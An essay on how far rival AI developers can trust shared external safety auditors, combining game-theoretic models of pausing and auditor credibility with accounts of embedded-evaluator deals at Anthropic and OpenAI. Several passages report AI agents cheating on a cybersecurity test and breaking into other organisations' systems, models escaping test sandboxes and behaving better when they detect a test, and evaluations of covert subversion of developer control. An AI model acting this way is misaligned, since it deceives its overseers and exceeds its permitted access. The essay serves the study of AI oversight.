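# Trust between rival AI developers in shared external safety auditors

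## What a shared safety auditor is and what rivals ask of it

A shared safety auditor is an outside body that examines the safety of AI systems at competing developers, which rely on its findings when deciding how to treat one another. Demand for one arises when, for example, two companies are each training a model stronger than anything they have released. Each would hold its model back for three months of extra safety tests, and accept the lost sales, if it were sure that the other was doing the same. But neither can enter the other's data centres or read its training records. Either could easily announce a delay without carrying it out, so an announcement proves little, and a company that believes a false one loses customers to its competitor.

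Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it alone goes ahead, 1 if both go ahead, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p, and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better only when p is above one half. Two companies that both like the safe outcome best will therefore still race if each thinks the other will probably break its word. An auditor's report can raise p, but it cannot do much by itself if going ahead alone is worth more. If that value were 4 instead of 2, going ahead would be worth 1 + 3p, which is more than 3p for any p. A report would then help only if a bad one brought a penalty or ended the deal.

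*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the problem as a race between two players. The result depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. An auditor has most to offer in the remaining case, which the preprint calls Trust, where both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

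Monitoring from outside does not work well here, though it would be cheaper. According to the same article, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because, unlike tests in the atmosphere, nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering users' questions.

Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies will agree on standards more easily if evaluators stationed permanently inside each company make compliance verifiable.

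In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments into other organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outsiders need the kind of inside access that OpenAI and Anthropic pledged in September.

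### Audits, evaluations and inspections

Companies and journalists use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside checks on the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, gives the most careful definitions. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming one specific claim, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the developer reported. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit must therefore end with an assurance to outsiders, whereas an evaluation can end with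 a measurement, such as the share of virology questions a model answered correctly.

In arms control, "inspection" means visiting a site and comparing what is there with what the owner has declared, on the assumption that the owner may be hiding something. An evaluator who tests whatever model the developer provides does not make that assumption.

An auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside body that examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports on them. An evaluator is an auditor that mainly tests models. An embedded evaluator does this inside the company, with access to its internal systems, and a state evaluator is a government body that tests models. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, distinguishes generating facts, as a test does, from analysing evidence that already exists. He expects outsiders to generate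 only a small part of the facts that matter in the most dangerous period, and the company to report the rest. If he is right, a rival also has to worry that the auditor may be reasoning well from incomplete evidence.

Developers also assess their own systems, which their staff know better than any outside auditor. But this means a company decides whether a model it wants to sell is safe enough to release.

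A rival developer can do the checking instead of a shared auditor. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did well at respecting the order of priority among instructions but less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The exercise shows that competitors can publish both praise and criticism of each other. But it covered only public models, and a company would be especially reluctant to let a competitor's engineers read its training code.

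OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the job of third parties as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three functions: confirming the developer's own work, testing the same claims by independent methods, and providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. The third may well make a model safer, but a rival learns little from it because its purpose is not to test the developer's claims.

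### The bodies that do the work

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. The same names keep coming up. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers.

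METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI agents. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model covertly working against its developer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits should run, and its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

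Three more bodies are part of a government or close to one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's evaluator, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is Britain's. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese research institutions.

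### What a rival has to believe

A developer that accepts a disadvantage because of an auditor's report has to believe that the auditor can find faults, applies the same standard to every developer, does not leak confidential information, and produces findings that have consequences. An auditor that fails on even one of these can be useless to a rival.

Rivals need a shared auditor to be competent as well as honest. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed all this and narrowed its assessment, but even a competitor that trusted its honesty would find little reassurance in a clean result after four days. More time would not remove every difficulty, since evaluators worry that models increasingly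 recognise tests and behave better during them. Testers also make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test set-up and its controls at two outside testing partners had let models act beyond the intended boundaries.

The demand for one standard is a demand for perceived impartiality, meaning that each party believes the auditor would report the same facts in the same way whichever rival they concerned. METR's position in late 2026 shows how this can fail through no fault of the auditor. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that METR staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI itself said in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the scope of METR's work there is narrower than METR had proposed. If METR found nothing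 alarming at either company, the two results would not mean the same thing, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had undergone the more demanding examination. OpenAI correctly replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, but their absence is what makes it difficult to hold both companies to one standard.

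An honest evaluator can still leak secrets by accident. An evaluator might learn at one company that a change in the training data halved its costs, then reveal this at the next company by asking an oddly well-informed question. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who say Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The usual safeguard is an information barrier, meaning rules or technology that keep what an auditor learns at one client from reaching another. But one of the people who spoke to Reuters pointed out that the facts a company most wants to protect are often the ones that bear on how risky its model is. Withholding those facts from an auditor protects them but also means the auditor will find few faults.

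UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A rival can conclude from this that the auditor is good at its job, but can't tell whether the finding changed the product. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

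These demands also conflict. Shlegeris describes reports in which the auditor reads private evidence and publishes only a conclusion, in effect "based on private facts, things look ok". Such a report protects the company's secrets, but a rival cannot use it to check the auditor's competence or fairness, so the rival must already be convinced of both to rely on it.

### Companies at home, companies abroad, and states

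How hard these demands are to meet depends on who the rivals are. Two companies in the same country are subject to the same laws and can sue a careless auditor in the same courts. They most fear losing trade secrets, and contracts are at least a familiar remedy for that.

Companies in different countries fear commercial disadvantage more. A developer may suspect that a foreign auditor will go easier on its own country's firms, or that the scheme exists to slow down foreigners. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times making the second charge against Amodei's plan, which it called an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since the plan combines cooperation on safety with tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Americans, in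 turn, have long believed that a pause would give China the advantage (Fortune, 2026).

Rival states mainly fear espionage. An inspector who can confirm that a safeguard is switched on may also learn how the model works, how well its owner guards it and what the military could do with it. Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to give each other access deep enough for real verification, and they propose independent auditors as go-betweens. They acknowledge that governments have inspected each other's missile facilities directly under arms-control agreements.

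States would also want auditors who trust the company less. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, which they compare to treaty verification, the auditor can rule out significant deception even by a company that takes every chance to cheat. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Rival companies might accept a lower level, at least where a lie would bring a lawsuit, but rival governments probably would not.

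### An auditor in common and an auditor that rivals use

An auditor can work for several rivals without being a shared auditor in the full sense. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, but Buck Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing the developers.

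He explains this as a trade-off. Comparable results put pressure on the company that comes out worst, so companies become less willing to hand over private information. An auditor that wants to inform the public about the overall level of risk may do better to blur the differences between companies. But two companies that are each waiting to learn whether the other has really stopped need to see those differences. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that depends on them, in which other developers pause related work when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. A report on the average risk across four companies could not trigger such a pause, because nobody could tell whose model had failed.

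Protecting secrets may push further in the same direction. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered only individuals, an organisation such as METR could still place separate teams at both companies and compare their conclusions in terms general enough to reveal no secrets. If it covered whole organisations, each company would have its own auditor, and each would again have to decide whether to trust its rival's.

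## When a rival believes an auditor's report

Whether two rivals share an auditor or rely on each other's, a company that reads a report must still decide whether to hold back. How sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back too depends on what it would lose by being wrong. In the earlier example, a company that held back alone got 0, and a 50% chance that its rival would hold back was enough. But a company that pauses while its rival launches might permanently lose customers and researchers. This example therefore changes the payoff for holding back alone to −3 and keeps the other invented values. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

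| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each company does best by doing what the other does, so it is stable for both to hold back or for both to go ahead. Which outcome they reach depends on what each believes about the other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is then 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from going ahead. Holding back is better only when p is above 0.8.

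### Five things that make restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a game of this kind to ask when competing AI companies will invest enough in safety. Let a be the payoff when both hold back, b the payoff for holding back alone, c the payoff for going ahead alone, and d the payoff when both go ahead. On their account a company should hold back if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. As long as a is greater than c and d is greater than b, that condition rearranges to:

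p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

A company loses d − b if it holds back when its rival does not, and gains a − c if it holds back when its rival does too. If c is greater than a, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the condition. Four change the payoffs, and therefore the threshold, while the fifth, trust, is p itself. The table shows the effect of improving each payoff in the example above by one point.

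| Factor | What improves | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 0.80 (no change) |
| Shared upside | Both hold back: 3 to 4 | 0.67 |
| Low exposure | Hold back alone: −3 to −2 | 0.75 |
| Low advantage | Go ahead alone: 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Shared downside | Both go ahead: 1 to 0 | 0.75 |

An auditor most obviously affects trust, but it can also move the threshold. Frequent reports reduce how much a company can lose, because learning within a week that a rival has resumed training does less harm than finding out after six months. A penalty for a bad report reduces the advantage of cheating. These effects reinforce each other, because a company that knows its rival has less to gain from cheating has more reason to expect it to comply.

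Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can build on itself, just as trust can. If A visibly loses confidence in B, B should expect less cooperation from A and lose confidence in A in turn. They therefore see some value in forgiveness, which keeps a single error or misreading from ending cooperation. This matters for auditing because even a good auditor sometimes raises a false alarm.

Their analysis simplifies in ways that make cooperation look harder in one respect and easier in another. The game has a single round, whereas real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other later. Very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round, though. The game also assumes that each side understands perfectly what the other has done. In practice, companies can comply to different degrees, and if an agreement is vague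 about what counts as a breach, even a perfect auditor cannot tell them whether one has happened.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that, before any audit, A puts the chance that B is complying at 0.6. This is below 0.8, so A would go ahead. An auditor then examines B and reports no violation. A believes the auditor is either impartial or captured by B. An impartial auditor flags 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant companies. A captured auditor never flags B.

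Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives A's new belief. If A thinks the auditor is impartial with probability 0.9, the steps are:

- Chance of a clean report if B complies: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955
- Chance of a clean report if B is cheating: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28
- A's new belief that B complies: (0.6 × 0.955) / (0.6 × 0.955 + 0.4 × 0.28) ≈ 0.84

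A now holds back. If A had thought the auditor only 50% likely to be impartial, the chances of a clean report would have been 0.975 and 0.60, and A's belief would have risen only to about 0.71. The same report would then not have changed A's decision. With these numbers, the break-even point is an 80% probability that the auditor is impartial.

Better tests would not make up for doubts about an auditor's impartiality. Even if an impartial auditor caught every violation and never raised a false alarm, a reader who gave it a 50% chance of being impartial would reach a belief of only 0.75. A second clean report from the original auditor also adds little. Even if its errors are independent of the first report's, it raises A's belief only from 0.71 to about 0.73, because a captured auditor would keep producing clean reports. An auditor that A fully trusts to be impartial, but that still misses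 a fifth of violations, brings A's belief to about 0.88, so a company with a threshold of 0.9 would need better tests as well.

Unlike a clean report, a flag has the same effect whether A trusted the auditor at 0.9 or at 0.5. Only an impartial auditor ever flags B in this example, so a flag lowers A's belief that B complies to about 0.09 in both cases. A suspicious reader therefore believes an auditor's accusations but discounts its reassurances, and a pause depends on reassurance. A clean report even lowers A's belief that the auditor is impartial, from 0.5 to about 0.39, because a captured auditor is more likely to issue one.

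### Two readers with opposite suspicions

So far A has been the only reader. But B needs the same assurance about A, and each worries that the auditor will cover up for the other.

Suppose the auditor has hired several senior people from A. B might think there is a 0.3 chance that the auditor would hide A's violations, while A sees only a 0.05 chance that it would hide B's. With the same starting belief and error rates as before, clean reports on both companies raise A's belief that B complies to 0.86 and B's belief that A complies to 0.77. Only A's belief passes the threshold, so B goes ahead. If A can work this out, it goes ahead too, even though it accepts that B complied last month, because its decision depends on what B will do next month.

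Hiring people from B instead might reverse the problem. Each company has to believe that the auditor is impartial enough and that the other company believes this too. An auditor that both trust at 0.85 is more useful here than one that A trusts at 0.95 and B at 0.7.

The captured auditor in the example only stays silent, but B also has reason to worry that one secretly favouring A might invent violations at B. If A thinks this is possible, it learns less from a flag against B, and accusations lose some of their advantage over reassurances.

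### When bias makes a messenger more believable

A well-known result about mediators in international disputes suggests that the most neutral auditor may not be the best choice for rivals. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models two states bargaining over a disputed good, one of which does not know how willing the other is to fight. A mediator with imperfect information about the opponent's willingness sends the uncertain state a message, and that state then decides how much to concede.

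A state concedes more when a mediator tells it that its opponent is determined to fight, and this makes war less likely. A neutral mediator who wants only to prevent war therefore has a reason to say the opponent will fight, whether or not that is true. The state knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who partly shares the state's interests would not want it to concede needlessly, so the state can believe that mediator's advice to concede. The bias has to stay within limits, since a mediator who cared about the disputed good even more than the state did might hide a real danger.

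Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig truthfully warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They knew he sympathized with Britain and did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic. Russian officials warned Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side, but also cites a dissenting account in which Russia was no longer aligned with Serbia and the threat of invasion mattered little.

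The idea that a statement against the speaker's own side carries special weight has a different origin. Kydd credits it to a 1985 model by Calvert, in which advisers have a fixed bias and do not choose whether to lie. Advice that goes against a known bias is then highly informative. The same applies to auditors. For example, an auditor friendly to B might flag only 20% of B's violations and wrongly flag B in only 1 of 200 audits when B is complying. A flag from this auditor would raise A's belief that B is cheating from 0.4 to 0.96, compared with 0.91 for a flag from the impartial auditor. But a clean report would be nearly worthless, raising A's belief that B is complying only from 0.6 to 0.65.

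Now suppose the auditor is friendly to A and eager to catch B. It flags 95% of B's violations, but it also flags B in 20% of audits when B has complied. If this auditor finds nothing, A's belief that B complies rises to 0.96. For a pause, then, A would be most persuaded by a clean report from an auditor that wanted to find a violation. But even if B always complied, it would face a 20% chance of a false accusation at every audit, and any such accusation could end the agreement.

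One part of Kydd's own result carries over to auditing. An auditor that cares above all about preserving a pause has a reason to play down a violation, because reporting it might restart the race. Its readers can see this and should discount its clean reports. Wanting the agreement to succeed therefore makes an auditor less credible, even if both companies want that too.

The recommendation to use a biased go-between applies less well to auditing. In *Which Side Are You On?* the message has to persuade only one side. Auditing is closer to the problem in Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, where a mediator tries to get two parties to trust each other enough to cooperate. In that setting, a mediator biased towards one side fails, and so does one that cares only about promoting cooperation. If the parties meet only once and the mediator does not value honesty for its own sake, it is credible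 only if it cares about the issue itself, takes a moderate position on it and would not lose too much from conflict. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be credible despite a limited amount of bias or indifference.

In both models, readers also cannot check the mediator's message. Kydd calls this "cheap talk", meaning communication that does not in itself make the sender worse off. But an auditor can publish its methods and evidence, and others may be able to repeat its tests or sue it for lying. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, similarly argues that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to expose their deceptions. An auditor differs most from a mediator when its report is detailed. A report that gives only a conclusion drawn from private facts is close to cheap talk, and Kydd's doubts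 about neutral mediators apply to it much more strongly.

### What an inspection gives away

If A is most convinced by an inspector of B who is A's friend, the simplest arrangement would be for the two companies to inspect each other. Rival states have seldom allowed this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle is what inspections reveal besides cheating. A visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles can also show the visitor how to attack it.

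In their model one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, k its cost, τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ the weight the states put on the next period. S is the surplus that the deal creates compared with what follows a detected breach, and G is what the arming state gains by being newly armed instead of being punished. A deal can deter secret cheating if:

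δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, since its arming becomes known either when it succeeds or when the monitor detects it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Solving for τ gives a minimum quality of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring has to be.

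The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit its knowledge. If detecting cheating requires more openness than that, no inspection scheme works, however much both sides would gain from a deal. If inspections revealed only cheating, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always make a deal, even when one of them was strongly tempted to cheat.

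The historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. They agreed to inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after both saw the risks as mild. The three sets of cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they were specifically chosen, so they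 cannot show how often the trade-off was decisive elsewhere.

Several of the model's assumptions matter for AI. It assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that the only important drawback of monitoring is the information it reveals. The main version lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both can. They expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian ones, and for sites that hold other secrets. Frontier AI has most of these features, although its data centres are big enough to find. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology, which makes a simple ban less attractive.

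For companies, the security requirement is mostly about trade secrets, and the first table shows how little leakage it takes to break a deal. Suppose that what A learns from inspecting B makes going ahead worth half a point more to A, whatever B does. A's threshold then rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A clean report from a completely trusted auditor could produce only 0.88, so A would still go ahead. Without the leak, the same report would have made A hold back.

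A shared auditor that tells A only whether B complied can ease this trade-off, and technical methods may one day let the auditor confirm some facts without seeing the secrets. But using an auditor replaces some of the danger of espionage with the risk that a company will doubt the auditor's impartiality. This is worthwhile only if each company trusts the auditor more than it trusts the other.

### Rewarding an auditor that finds nothing

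A rival that reads a clean report needs to know that the auditor looked carefully, because even an honest auditor may not have. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants to pay for thorough audits but can't tell thorough auditors from careless ones in advance. Auditors first choose whether to invest in good tools. Companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Some companies do so only when they face a good auditor.

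In the main example a good auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and, before any government payment, loses 1 unit. A careless one detects nothing and breaks even. A flat payment to every auditor changes nothing, because being careless remains cheaper. The model therefore compares two other schemes, each with a payment of 1.2. One is a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches, which Bova et al. call an Adversarial Incentive. The other, a Vigilant Incentive, pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government later discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. Their formulas give these payoffs:

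| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Clawback: good auditor | Clawback: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains most of the results. Under the bounty, a good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe behaviour. Spending more on bounties does not help. Under the clawback scheme, the good auditor earns 0.2 for the unsafe behaviour it prevented, while the careless one has to repay its fee.

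Bova et al. simulate auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers. With the bounty, careless auditing becomes the norm in exactly the situations where society would want companies to be safer than they choose to be. With the clawback, many auditors become good and unsafe behaviour falls. Some remains because, as the first row shows, a careless auditor earns more than a good one if companies are safe whatever the auditor does, so standards slip until companies notice. Mixing the schemes is risky because the benefits of the clawback collapse when bounties make up 20% of the incentive, although a 10% share does limited damage.

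Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future business by catching violators. Rivals judging a shared auditor could easily create such a bounty. As the Bayesian example showed, a suspicious reader has good reason to lose confidence in an auditor that never finds violations, but an auditor that deters cheating will also find none. If the auditor tries to keep that reader's confidence by looking for violations to announce, it may exaggerate minor ones. Rivals would do better to judge the auditor on what it missed, which requires another way to discover serious failures afterwards.

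Wide acceptance of an auditor is also weak evidence of its quality. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition for users between an AI agent that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. Under certain conditions, once the self-auditing agent passes a critical share of users, it almost always takes over and then stays dominant even if its measure of harm does not match what the community values. The model has no outside auditor, so it applies only loosely to rival developers, but an auditor that everyone uses because everyone else does could become similarly hard to replace.

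The clawback result depends on conditions that may not hold among rival AI developers. It requires a government that can force companies to accept audits and can discover for itself what the auditors missed. The simulation has 50 companies and 50 auditors. Cutting the auditors to 10 makes no difference, but the scheme works less well with only 10 companies, and few companies are at the frontier of AI development. Bova et al. do not model capture, though they acknowledge that the rewards for reaching the market first might be large enough for a company to outbid any government incentive. They also assume that a good auditor constrains every company equally, which no longer holds if countries set different requirements. Bova et al. expect large economies to be reluctant to enforce commitments that would put them behind a rival.

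## What developers let an outside evaluator see and publish

A company that reads a clean report on its rival has to know what the auditor could examine and what the rival could remove before publication. The auditor's contract with the rival determines both. Until 2026, companies mostly brought in outsiders to test what their models could do and to find gaps in their safeguards, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and the GPT-5 tests covered areas including scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first work with OpenAI and Anthropic as an informal pilot and said it had no formal arrangements with the companies yet.

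### From pledge to contract

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and he said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced on the same day that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and days later OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

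Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to be making concessions to some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it would comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it removes confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

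A company that gives up all say over an evaluator's conclusions can still have considerable control over the report if it decides which supporting facts are confidential. Some contracts already in use, including one seen by Reuters, can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. By September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

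### What evaluators may look at

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

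With this kind of access, METR does not have to know in advance what to ask for. An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to engineers might find out that the engineers ran a safety test three times and reported the best result, which a request for the test results alone might not reveal. Anthropic no longer controls which questions METR thinks to ask, but it still withholds the three excluded categories.

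So far METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers:

- **First tier:** the evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Second tier:** the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
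- **Third tier:** the evaluator gets employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Giving new evaluators the least access and freedom is reasonable for a company that does not yet know whether they can keep information confidential. But an evaluator that hopes to be given more has a reason to be gentle in its first report, and a rival developer reading that report would know this.

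Anthropic compares the top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It lists four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet. They need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, access that extends to how it trained its models and how its safeguards work, and the freedom to publish. Anthropic's first-tier evaluators don't meet one of these conditions.

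OpenAI took a different approach in the agreements it signed with four organisations on 16 November. It gives each evaluator the resources that a particular assessment requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, intermediate versions of models ("checkpoints") and conversations with staff. Apollo Research has published the most detail. Its six researchers will spend four months testing four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

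- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For this work Apollo can read relevant code and datasets, query checkpoints and examine reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. It will see the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers only the claims, models and periods that Apollo has agreed with OpenAI, so Apollo would have no right to examine a model outside the agreement, even if it began to misbehave.

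OpenAI may also withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. An outsider will find that promise hard to check, because the same training record can contain both trade secrets and unfavourable data. Apollo's best protection is its right to list the questions it could not assess.

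METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. Its first assessment at OpenAI looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from monitoring systems. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that a second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitors recognise such behaviour, but that the two sides were still discussing its scope in November.

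Besides looking for gaps in OpenAI's safety tests, Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study would be especially useful to a rival, since a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

### Keeping one client's secrets from another

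Model architecture is the design of the neural network, such as how its layers connect and how it handles information from much earlier in a text. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to withhold it from METR, which also works for Anthropic's competitors. A valuable design idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so an evaluator could easily reveal it to another client by accident. Sharing a log of one model's misbehaviour carries less commercial risk because it does little to help a rival build a better model.

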